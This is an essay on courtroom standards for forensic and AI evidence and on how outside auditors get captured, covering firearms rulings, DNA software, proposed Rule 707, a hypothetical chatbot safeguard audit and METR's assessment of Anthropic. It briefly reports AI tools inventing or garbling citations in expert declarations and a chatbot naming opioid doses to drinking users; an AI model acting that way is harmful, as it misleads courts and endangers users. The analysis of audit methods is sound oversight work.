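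Most of these judges still admitted the evidence and limited only what the examiner could say. Some allowed "more likely than not", others "a reasonable degree of ballistic certainty", and others only a statement that the gun "cannot be excluded". None of these phrases is based on a measured error rate, and jurors may not hear much difference between them.

Maryland's highest court went further in 2023. Someone had shot Ivan Aguirre-Herrera five times in the house he shared with Kobina Abruquah, who owned a Taurus revolver. The trial judge told the examiner not to claim any degree of certainty, but let him tell the jury that the bullets had been fired from the Taurus. The Supreme Court of Maryland worked through the Daubert questions and five further ones, and decided by four votes to three that he should not have said so. Its answers to the original five were:

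| Question | The court's answer on firearms comparison |
|---|---|
| Testing | Researchers can test it, and even its critics want more tests |
| Peer review | Mixed, because the two best studies had not been through it |
| Error rate | Low in studies, but perhaps not in real cases |
| Standards | Rules for handling evidence, but none for how much similarity makes a match |
| Acceptance | Neutral, because examiners accept it and outside scientists have criticised it |

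Chief Justice Fader avoided the main weakness of the Frye test when he considered whether the method was generally accepted. He gave weight to the examiners' views but would not rely only on a group "dependent for its livelihood" on the method.

He treated error rates more carefully than the survey of judges might suggest. The larger study's false positive rate for bullets was about 0.7%, but it would rise to 10.13% if he also counted the "inconclusive" answers in which examiners leaned towards a match. Results also depended on the gun. Examiners correctly matched 89.7% of the bullet sets from Beretta pistols but only 56.6% of those from Rugers, and nobody knew what the rate would be for a Taurus.

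Examiners were also inconsistent. When they saw bullets from different guns a second time, they put them in the same category 65% of the time. A second examiner agreed with the first on only 31% of such sets. Some of those disagreements were small, since the scale has three grades of "inconclusive", but merging the nearest categories raised agreement only to 49%. In real laboratories, a second examiner usually checks each match, yet an expert with decades of experience testified that he knew of no case in which the second examiner had disagreed. This may be because the second examiner knows the first one's answer.

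The court concluded that an examiner could say whether the marks on the bullets were consistent with the Taurus, but could not state without qualification that the bullets came from it. The unqualified opinion had the gap between data and conclusion that the Supreme Court had described in Joiner, and Abruquah got a new trial.

The dissenting judges thought the majority had taken over a decision that belonged to the trial judge, who had held long hearings and weighed the evidence. That is a serious objection, because an appeal court is supposed to correct only clear mistakes. The firearms examiners' association, AFTE, also disagreed with the ruling and complained that the court was vague about what counts as "unqualified" testimony.

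Courts have since reached different conclusions. In *State v. Adams*, Egan (2025) overturned convictions in Oregon because prosecutors had not shown that the matching method was scientifically valid. The Oregon Court of Appeals (2025) applied that decision in a later case and quoted Egan's concern that each examiner has a different error rate.

In New Jersey, by contrast, a trial judge ruled that precedent required the court to treat firearms comparison as reliable (New Jersey Courts). Colorado's appeal court approved the evidence without a hearing, partly because the expert had acknowledged the method's shortcomings (Colorado Lawyer, *People v. Rodriguez-Ortiz*). The Colorado Supreme Court (2026) agreed in February to review that decision, and its *Case Opinions* (2026) list showed no ruling as of 23 November.

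Morgan Lewis' *NJ Supreme Court Issues Landmark Decision on Reliability of Fingerprint Evidence* (2026) reports that New Jersey's highest court has ordered a hearing on the reliability of fingerprint evidence. The law firm represented the Innocence Project's lawyers in the case, so its choice of the word "landmark" partly reflects its side's win. The order is still significant, because fingerprint comparison has better evidence behind it than most pattern-matching methods, and judges had accepted it for about a century.

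### What a judge's ruling certifies

A decision to admit an expert applies to one opinion and depends on the evidence that the two sides gave one judge. The Maryland court would not consider studies that the trial judge had not seen, including Houston's results from fake firearms cases. In June 2026 the same court limited its ruling further when Killough (2026) wrote, in *State v. Thornton & Dunbar*, that Abruquah decided one case and did not ban unqualified firearms testimony in general. Another Maryland judge with a better set of studies could therefore allow the kind of testimony that the court rejected in 2023.

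Judges often do not assess an expert's method because no one asks them to. At the trial of Kyeem King in Maryland, a firearms examiner told the jury without qualification that bullets and cartridges came from a gun linked to King (Daily Record, 2026). The jury convicted him of two murders. His lawyers had never requested a hearing on the method or objected to the examiner's conclusions, so the trial should not be counted as a court's acceptance of firearms comparison.

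Even after a full hearing, the judge decides only whether the opinion is reliable enough for a jury to hear, on the assumption that the other side will challenge it. She does not have to find that it is correct, and the rules set no maximum error rate. An exclusion means only that the party offering the opinion did not show that it was reliable enough, and both the Maryland and New Jersey courts said that better research could change the result.

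An AI auditor who advertises that courts have accepted her testimony should therefore expect clients to ask whether anyone challenged her method, what error rate she gave the judge, and how much of her opinion the judge let the jury hear.

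## AI audit findings as evidence in court

The questions a judge must ask about AI evidence depend on who offers it and why. A prosecutor may offer a program's output, such as a calculation linking a suspect's DNA to a gun, and the judge then needs to know whether the program works. An expert may testify about how an AI system behaves, such as how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice, and the judge then has to examine the expert's tests. When a person harmed by a model sues its developer, both sides may use the same audit report to argue over whether the developer was careful. Even if the audit is accurate, the jury must still decide what a careful developer would have done.

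### Software that separates mixed DNA

Courts have for years dealt with machine output from probabilistic genotyping software, which interprets mixtures of DNA. A gun that several people have handled may carry such a mixture, with overlapping profiles. Analysts are unreliable when they separate the profiles by their own judgment, as PCAST found, so many laboratories now use this software.

The program compares two explanations of the same data. For a mixture from three people, it calculates a likelihood ratio:

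LR = P(data | suspect and two unknown people) / P(data | three unknown people)

To estimate these probabilities, it tries a very large number of possible combinations of profiles and gives more weight to those that would produce a pattern like the one in the sample. A ratio of 1,000 means that the data are 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed. It does not mean that the odds are 1,000 to 1 that he did, because those also depend on the other evidence:

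odds after the test = LR × odds before the test

If the other evidence puts the odds at 1 to 10,000, a likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises them only to 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9%.

The best-known American ruling is *United States v. Gissantaner*. After a neighbour reported that Daniel Gissantaner, a convicted felon, had a gun, police in Michigan found a pistol in a chest that belonged to his roommate. A program called STRmix estimated that Gissantaner had supplied only about 7% of the DNA in a sample from the pistol, but it gave a likelihood ratio of 49 million in favour of his being a contributor.

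The trial judge excluded this evidence. According to Duke Law's *Amicus Brief in Gissander* (2020), the judge focused on the state police laboratory, which had not properly validated the software for samples this complex. Gissantaner's share of the sample was also far below the 20% minimum at which PCAST considered such programs reliable.

The appeal court reversed the ruling in 2021 and held that STRmix was reliable. Sutton cited a study that tested the program on people known not to be in a mixture. The program wrongly linked them to the mixture less than 1% of the time, mostly with low ratios. This partly addresses the trial judge's concern. An average over many mixtures does not show how the program performs on a 7% contributor in one laboratory, but a false ratio as high as 49 million would be very unusual.

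In *United States v. Anderson*, Chief Judge Brann found that every Daubert factor favoured a rival program, TrueAllele. The Third Circuit, the federal appeal court that covers Pennsylvania, has also held TrueAllele admissible and agreed with nearly all of Sutton's reasoning. But two respectable programs can give different results. In a New York murder case in 2016, TrueAllele's result was inconclusive, while STRmix's implicated the defendant, Oral Hillary. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the state police laboratory had not done its own validation, and later acquitted Hillary.

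### Fights over source code

Defence lawyers have often asked to read the source code of these programs, and the makers have replied that it is a trade secret. In *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey murder case, TrueAllele's maker offered to let a defence expert read the program's code, about 170,000 lines, under supervision and take only handwritten notes. In 2021 an appeal court ordered fuller access under a protective order, which forbids the expert to share what she learns. Illinois lets AI developers impose conditions on their auditors much like those the company offered.

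Reading a program's code can reveal behaviour that ordinary tests miss. New York City's medical examiner's office wrote its own program for analysing DNA mixtures. In 2016 the federal judge Valerie Caproni ordered the office to show the code to the defence. The defence's expert found that the program sometimes dropped data from its calculation without alerting the analyst. The office maintained that this made little difference to the results, but a defendant could not have challenged the step without knowing it existed.

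Source code would help an AI auditor less, because nobody can read a language model's weights like a program. She needs to run the exact model many times, with the public version's filters and settings, and an opposing expert needs to be able to do the same.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 already covers an expert who relies on a program's output, but not output presented without an expert. For example, a police officer might type a question into a facial recognition program and report the answer without knowing how the program works. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a draft Rule 707, which would have applied Rule 702's reliability requirements to such "machine-generated" evidence.

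The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments on the draft. The comment period closed in February 2026. According to the committee's May report (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026), most critics thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. A few saw no problem yet to solve, but others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that prosecutors were already offering AI output without experts. Some commenters wanted to require an expert every time.

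The committee rewrote the draft to cover a "product of artificial intelligence" that a party offers without an expert but that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. Under the new text:

- the party offering the output must meet the same four requirements that Rule 702 sets for an expert's testimony;
- that party must ordinarily call an expert to explain how the system produced the output reliably, though a judge may accept other proof in "exceptional circumstances";
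- the other side must get reasonable notice;
- the rule does not apply to facts that a judge may accept without proof.

The draft note accompanying the text would matter most to AI auditors. Under it, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, whether others can reproduce or audit the output, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have had access to the system. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party offering the result has not shown it to be reliable. That party could overcome this by having an expert explain how the developer trained the system and by producing validation studies that show a low error rate. This is a sensible compromise for language models, because researchers can measure their errors much more easily than they can explain a particular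 answer.

None of this is in force. On 7 May the advisory committee decided to hear from technical experts before publishing the new draft for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that any version was more than three years from taking effect. In June the committee above it agreed to send the rule back for more study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The advisory committee opened its 15 October meeting with a panel on deepfakes, a separate problem, according to Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

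Some critics feared that the rule would encourage lawyers to do without experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this", as quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She seems to be right, and if so, lawyers can still do without experts while the rule is delayed.

Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarises law professor Jeffrey Bellin's alternative proposal to extend the hearsay rule, with its exceptions, to statements by AI. The rule generally bars witnesses from repeating what another person told them outside court. The advisory committee doubts that hearsay law fits AI, because its usual remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, and a lawyer cannot cross-examine a program in that way. Bellin's approach would stop an officer from testifying that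 ChatGPT had identified the culprit, but it seems less suited to deciding whether a DNA program handles a particular kind of mixture.

The same gap could affect AI audits, because firms increasingly use AI agents to search for flaws. If an employee only starts the agent and prints its findings, nobody in court can say how often such an agent reports a flaw that doesn't exist.

### The judges' manual

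The fourth edition of the Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a handbook for federal judges, has a new chapter on AI. In that chapter, *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, Baker and Hobart (2025) advise judges to assess each AI application separately, for the purpose at hand. They do not expect a leading case to settle the matter for AI as one did for ordinary DNA analysis, because AI systems differ so much and keep changing.

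Stanford researchers trained a program to find tuberculosis in chest X-rays. It seemed to outperform doctors, but outside scientists noticed that it also used marks at the edge of the image showing that the X-ray came from a portable machine. Hospitals use those machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the marks helped the program guess who was sick. Measuring its error rate on X-rays from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem.

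Baker and Hobart are sceptical of developers who refuse to disclose how a system works. Judges can already seal records and issue protective orders, so a party that wants to use an AI output should either disclose the important information about it or be barred from using it. Baker and Hobart also warn that a system may have changed since it produced the output in dispute.

The chapter consists largely of questions and gives no maximum error rate. Its main examples are facial recognition and programs that predict reoffending. It is more useful for cross-examining an AI auditor than for deciding whether her test was good enough.

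### Experts who testify about AI

Baker and Hobart knew of no court that had applied the Daubert factors to AI when they wrote. They evidently did not count DNA software as AI, since it mostly relies on statistical models that people wrote by hand. Judges have since considered evidence from a few experts on language models, but two of the clearest rulings depended on the experts' citations.

In January 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota excluded a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. The state had hired him to help defend its ban on election deepfakes in *Kohls v. Ellison*. Hancock had used GPT-4o to help draft the declaration, which cited articles that did not exist. The judge did not doubt his qualifications, but she could no longer trust the declaration because of the false citations.

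A few months later, in *Concord Music v. Anthropic*, music publishers and Anthropic disagreed about how many of Claude's conversations they needed to sample to estimate how often users asked for song lyrics. Such requests were rare. Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, submitted a declaration on the sample size. Anthropic's lawyers had used Claude to format one of its citations, and Claude gave the wrong title and authors for a real article. The magistrate judge struck the paragraph containing the citation and gave the rest of the declaration less weight.

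Judge Vince Chhabria relied on tests of AI models' behaviour in June 2025, when he decided a copyright claim brought by authors in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Experts had used prompts designed to make Meta's Llama models reproduce the authors' books, and had never obtained more than about 50 words from any book. This helped Meta, but Chhabria was not ruling on a challenge to the experts' methods. His finding concerned those books and the prompts the experts had tried, so it would be weak evidence about another book.

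An auditor can draw some practical lessons from these rulings, such as the need to check every reference by hand. But the judges did not have to decide whether a measured failure rate met Rule 702, so the rulings do not show how a judge would assess one.

### An audit report in a lawsuit

Illinois developers will have to publish their audit reports, with redactions, so a person harmed by a model could quote one in the complaint that starts her lawsuit. Her lawyers could then ask the judge to order the developer to hand over the full version and the auditor's notes. The Attorney General could use a report in the same way when seeking penalties.

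Developers will probably argue that some of this material is privileged, but they may struggle to protect an audit that the law requires. After Capital One's 2019 data breach, the bank's lawyers commissioned a report from the security firm Mandiant. A federal judge ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing, because the bank would have needed a similar one for business reasons even without a lawsuit. An annual statutory audit is even harder to present as preparation for a trial.

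An audit report that reaches the courtroom may still be hearsay if a party offers it to prove that its findings are true. The plaintiff can avoid this problem by offering the report only to prove that the developer had received a warning. If she wants the jury to believe the auditor's conclusions, the safest course is to call the auditor to testify, who will then have to satisfy the rules for expert witnesses.

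A clean audit report helps the developer but does not decide the case, because a developer that follows its own framework may still be careless if the framework is weak. American courts have long refused to let an industry set its own standard of care. In the *T.J. Hooper* case, decided in 1932, two barges had sunk in a storm off New Jersey. The owner of the tugs towing them argued that few tugs carried working radios to receive weather reports, but the court still held the owner liable.

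### California's abandoned presumption

Earlier versions of California's SB 813 would have given a clean audit much more weight. At first it would have been a defence to lawsuits over a certified model, and later it would have created a presumption of reasonable care, which the person suing could try to rebut.

The defence could have ended a case. The effect of the presumption is harder to judge, because a plaintiff in a negligence case already has to prove that the defendant was careless. If she could have rebutted the presumption with ordinary evidence of carelessness, a certificate might have changed little except how the jury saw the developer. If she had needed unusually strong evidence, the presumption would have been close to immunity.

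Supporters reasonably argued that protection from lawsuits would encourage developers to hire an IVO voluntarily. But jurors would have had to start from a presumption based on a test whose error rate nobody had measured. The certificate might also have covered an earlier version of the model. Without the presumption, jurors can weigh an audit alongside the other evidence.

### A claim that a safeguard fails 8% of the time

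Suppose a man dies after taking the number of opioid tablets that a chatbot recommended, and his family sues the developer. The chatbot had a safeguard meant to stop it from recommending doses to people who had been drinking. The family's expert, an auditor, ran 500 test conversations in English, each at least 20 messages long, in which the user mentioned drinking and asked how many tablets to take. The chatbot named a dose in 40 of them, so she plans to testify that the safeguard fails in 8% of such conversations.

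Rule 702 first requires the auditor to be qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. A certificate in auditing management systems would do little to qualify her. She should bring a list of similar tests she has run and, if possible, her results on chatbots with known flaws. She may also need a toxicologist to explain which answers were dangerous.

**Will the testimony help the jury?** The man's transcript shows that the safeguard failed him. The 8% figure helps with a separate question, whether the developer should have found and fixed the weakness. The auditor therefore needs to show that the man's conversation fell within the class she tested, and that the developer could have run a similar test before he died. If he had written only three messages, her figure might not help the jury.

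**Does it rest on sufficient facts or data?** With 40 failures in 500 independent conversations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 11%. But suppose she wrote 25 scripts and ran each one 20 times. Runs of the same script tend to have the same result, so they contain less information than 500 different conversations. Statisticians adjust for this with the formula:

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

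In this formula, n is the total number of conversations, m is the number of runs per script, and r measures how alike the runs of one script are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If r is 0.3, her 500 conversations give as much information as about 75 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 4% to 16%. She needs to keep every transcript, including those from runs she abandoned, and a record of how she chose the scripts. To estimate how often the safeguard fails for real users, she also needs a random sample of real conversations, which only the developer can supply.

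**Does it come from reliable principles and methods?** Suppose she used a language model to mark the transcripts. To check it, human experts marked a random sample without seeing its answers. They found that it caught 95% of real failures but also flagged 2% of safe replies. She can correct for both kinds of error:

true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (catch rate − false positive rate)

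The corrected failure rate is (0.08 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02), or about 6.5%. An auditor who told the jury 8% would overstate it by nearly a quarter. Her file should contain the human marks, the exact version of the grader, and a definition of failure written before she saw any results. A second team's attempt to repeat the test would also strengthen the file.

**Did she apply the method reliably to this case?** The man may have used the chatbot in March through a phone app with its own filters, while she tested it in September through an API. She needs evidence that the model, filters and settings were the same, or a saved copy of the March version. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, can show that nobody has altered the copy since. If she did the work during an Illinois audit, the developer may have restricted her note-taking and copying, so she should have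 got its agreement beforehand to preserve the transcripts and the model.

If the judge admits her testimony, the auditor can tell the jury that this version of the chatbot named a dose about 6.5% of the time in conversations of this kind, and explain the margin of error. She should not say that the chatbot is unsafe in general or that the developer was negligent, because her tests don't show either.

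## Who pays the expert and who controls the work

In the opioid lawsuit, the family hired the auditor who measured how often the chatbot's safeguard failed. The developer would probably hire its own expert, who might well report a lower failure rate. Neither expert would have to lie, because each decides which conversations to test and how to mark the doubtful ones, and can easily find good reasons for the choices that suit the client.

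An overseer is captured when it serves the interests of those it oversees or works for. Bribes can cause this, but so can ordinary working arrangements. Pressure may come from whoever pays the expert, chooses her, sets the scope of her work, controls what she may see and publish, or might hire her next. Independence rules often cover payment but omit many of the other sources of pressure.

### Laboratories that earn money from convictions

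*The Criminal Justice System Creates Incentives for False Convictions* (Roger Koppl and Meghan Sacks, 2013) lists state laws and local rules under which a crime laboratory receives a fee only if the court convicts the defendant. In North Carolina, a convicted defendant had to pay $600 for the laboratory's work to the agency that ran it. In Broward County, Florida, the fee was $50 for drunk driving and $100 for a drug offence. A laboratory in Louisiana received $10 for every speeding conviction, and its director called court costs its only stable source of funding.

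When an analyst at such a laboratory clears a suspect, her employer loses the fee. She is not paid the fee personally, and Koppl and Sacks did not measure whether these laboratories report more false positives than others. Still, the arrangement is hard to defend, because a government could provide the same funding by paying a flat price for every test, whatever the result.

Illinois forbids fees of this kind for AI audits, but an auditor with a fixed fee can still lose money over a critical report. Suppose she charges $2 million a year and expects to keep the client for five more years. If a critical report would make the client 40 percentage points more likely to drop her, it would cost her 0.4 × 5 × $2 million, or $4 million, in expected fees, twice what she earns for writing it. A client that chooses its own auditor can also shop for a lenient one. Federal News Network's *I audit tech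 companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from inside the industry, warns that careless auditors can undercut careful ones.

### When the police run the laboratory

Most public crime laboratories in the United States belong to a police force or another law-enforcement agency. The National Research Council recommended in 2009 that governments remove them from the control of police and prosecutors, but few have done so. One exception is Houston, whose laboratory left the police department in 2014 after years of scandal and now tests itself with fake cases.

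North Carolina's State Bureau of Investigation ran its own laboratory. In 2010, two former FBI officials, Chris Swecker and Michael Wolf, reviewed the laboratory's old blood cases. Analysts first used a quick chemical test that reacts to blood but also to other substances, then a more specific one. In about 230 cases between 1987 and 2003, they reported a positive result from the first test but left out a negative or inconclusive result from the second. Greg Taylor spent nearly 17 years in prison for murder after the laboratory reported signs of blood on his truck without mentioning that the follow-up test was negative. A panel of judges declared him innocent in 2010.

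The chemistry in these cases was fine, so a proficiency test that checked only the analysts' measurements would not have found the problem. A laboratory whose main readers are detectives has less reason to notice that it is leaving out what the defence needs, though an independent laboratory could also adopt a bad reporting policy.

Police also decide which evidence a laboratory receives, and even an accurate laboratory cannot help with cases it is never sent. In 2009 a prosecutor found about 11,000 rape kits in a Detroit police storage building, most of which police had never sent for testing.

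Forensic pathologists face similar pressures. In many California counties the sheriff is also the coroner, so he makes the final decision on whether a death caused by his own deputies was a homicide. The pathologist Bennet Omalu resigned from San Joaquin County's service in 2017, accusing the sheriff of interfering in cases in which officers had killed someone. The sheriff denied it, but the county soon moved the work to an independent medical examiner. The National Association of Medical Examiners' 2013 position paper on independence cites a survey in which 70% of the pathologists who responded had experienced pressure to influence their findings. Those who had felt pressure were probably more likely to respond, but the problem is evidently not rare. Reviewers in Maryland have since questioned dozens of rulings on deaths in custody.

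Mississippi's problem was that, for about two decades, county coroners and prosecutors could largely choose their own pathologist. They mostly chose Steven Hayne, whose forensic credentials came partly from the American College of Forensic Examiners. He testified that he did at least 1,200 autopsies a year, each for a fee. The medical examiners' association recommends no more than 250. Officials who liked his findings had little reason to question his workload.

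### The same files, scored for different sides

None of these cases can show whether experts favour the side that hires them, such as the prosecution, because they adapt to their client or because the client picks experts who already think that way.

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess four sex offenders from the same files. The researchers chose at random which experts to tell they were working for the prosecution and which for the defence, so neither side could pick experts who already favoured it. Each expert met briefly with a lawyer who pretended to represent the assigned side.

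Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defense. The gap reached 0.85 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defense expert about 73% of the time. The lawyers had not selected sympathetic experts, and the pay did not depend on the score, so believing that they worked for one side was apparently enough to shift the experts' scores.

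The experts used two scoring systems, and the gap between the two sides was larger on the Psychopathy Checklist, which requires more judgment, for example about how much remorse an offender feels. The other system, Static-99R, mostly uses facts such as age and previous convictions. An AI auditor who counts completed tasks under a definition she fixed beforehand should therefore have less room to favour her client than one who judges whether a developer's safety culture is "adequate". Unfortunately, Illinois asks auditors for a good deal of this kind of judgment.

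The defence expert would still give the higher score in about a quarter of such pairs, so the effect was also far from total. In real trials, lawyers can choose experts as well as influence them, so the two effects may add up.

### Random auditors for Gujarat's factories

The best evidence on how to prevent capture comes from Gujarat, India. Large polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution board. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the board for two years to test a different arrangement, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

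They took 473 plants and put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules. The other plants went on as before. For the plants in the new scheme:

- the researchers assigned an auditor at random, so a plant could not pick a friendly one;
- a central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, set above what plants usually paid;
- independent engineers went back to some plants and measured the same chimneys again;
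- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat checks.

The researchers also sent engineers to take readings at plants under the old rules. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. Gujarat's pollution board later adopted random assignment.

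The trial tested all four changes together, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat checks or the higher pay. The cut in pollution also depended on a regulator that acted on bad reports. The board could shut a plant down, so owners had a reason to clean up once they could no longer buy a good reading.

An AI regulator could fairly easily copy the way auditors are assigned and paid. Repeat checks would be harder because AI evaluators often disagree about what to measure, whereas two teams of engineers measuring the same chimney can expect similar numbers. A regulator might start with audit questions that have clear answers, such as whether the developer ran a promised test before release.

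### After Arthur Andersen

In American financial auditing, by contrast, companies pay their own auditors. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid huge debts. Enron collapsed the next year, and the scandal put Andersen out of business.

Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. It registers and can punish the firms that audit listed companies, and it inspects a sample of their audits. A compulsory levy, mostly on listed companies, pays for the board. Congress also banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to audit clients. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors now makes the choice.

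Inspection seems to have improved audits. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016) compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some of them in countries that would not let the board inspect their audit firms. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weak internal controls. In 2024, inspectors still judged that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence in 39% of the audits they reviewed, down from 46% the year before. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because inspectors deliberately choose risky ones.

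The prospect of working for the firms they inspected also compromised some inspectors. In 2015 the accounting firm KPMG hired a board employee, who brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits that inspectors planned to review. Other leaks followed, and KPMG staff used them to revise audit files before the inspectors arrived. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

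New York City has required AI audits since 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses software to screen job applicants must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year and must publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races:

impact ratio = selection rate for one group / selection rate for the most selected group

If the software selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the software. The law bars auditors who helped develop the software or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, but the employer or vendor still picks and pays the auditor.

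The bigger weakness was the rules' narrow scope. The city's rules cover software only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human decision. Each employer decides for itself whether the rules apply to its hiring.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes how 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 published audits and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give applicants. The missing audits do not prove that the other employers broke the law, because some did not use the kind of software the law covers and others could have decided that theirs was exempt. The researchers called this situation, in which an outsider can't tell whether an employer broke the law or was not covered by it, "null compliance".

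The city could have investigated but did little. In an audit of the city's enforcement published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had received only two complaints in about two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% never reached the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the state auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

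The CDT warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". New York's employers do not seem to have gained much protection, since so few published anything. But the law let them decide whether to be audited, which made the auditor's independence almost irrelevant.

### The 12-month job ban California dropped

California's AB 1405 deals with independence in more detail. The enacted text, as CalMatters reproduces it, differs from the draft of April 2025 on several points:

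| Issue | April 2025 draft | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a job with the auditee | Not within 12 months after the audit | Not while working on the audit |
| Looking for such a job | No rule | Not while working on the audit |
| Having worked for the auditee | No audit for 12 months afterwards | The same, but only if the job involved the subject of the audit |
| Checking one's own work | No rule | Not allowed |
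| Money | No financial interest except the audit fee | No interest likely to impair independence; a reasonable fee is acceptable |

The Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in its analysis of the draft that the 12-month bans were there "to prevent possible collusion". Under the enacted text, an auditor can apply for a job with the developer within days of finishing her report. The enacted text improves on the draft by barring her from negotiating for a job during the audit, but she can still know that the developer is hiring and that a harsh report might count against her.

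There is a reasonable case for dropping the longer ban. Few people can evaluate frontier models, and AI developers are among their most likely employers. A specialist who could not join any company she had audited in the past year might refuse to become an auditor. Under a compromise Congress adopted for accountants in 2002, an audit firm usually loses a client if someone who worked on that client's audit takes a top financial job there within a year. The accountant can still accept the job, but her old firm has a reason to discourage it.

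California could still bring back a waiting period, because the law lets the Government Operations Agency add standards on independence. Those standards might not bind licensed accountants, whom the state treats as independent if they follow their own profession's rules. However, the law has no equivalent of Gujarat's main reform, so the developer may choose its auditor, keep her as long as it likes and drop her after a bad report.

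Concern about future employers extends beyond auditors. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a committee chair asked ministers why Matt Clifford could take a lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a British public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. The chair also asked whether stepping back from particular decisions is enough to manage such a conflict.

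### METR inside Anthropic

The most intensive outside assessment of an AI developer so far took place in 2026, when METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks from August to October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on model performance, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

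METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on the method of analysis, and was 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. Lorica adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

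METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins by disclosing that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so readers will struggle to judge which figure to believe. Anthropic made the redactions on the grounds that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether the redactions mattered. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This is much better than what the North Carolina laboratory did, because readers at least know what is missing.

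METR's terms with Anthropic have improved quickly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an older agreement that let Anthropic redact any part of the review or stop its publication. Anthropic did neither, though it suggested some small changes that METR accepted. Under the newer terms, Anthropic cannot veto findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). It can require redactions only in categories agreed beforehand, but it decides what belongs in them.

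METR has also criticised the company in public. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and badly framed questions. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

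Part of that dispute was about wording. In its public report in August, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic was less sure and called a speed-up above two plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures. An outsider with only the public report could not have noticed the difference, so access to the private version made METR's criticism possible.

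These criticisms are good evidence against crude capture, especially since Anthropic gave METR more access after the first one. But Anthropic could have refused that access, because nothing yet obliges developers to admit evaluators. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that in September the company declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing. An evaluator that depends on access for all its work has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that grant it, even if it takes no money from them.

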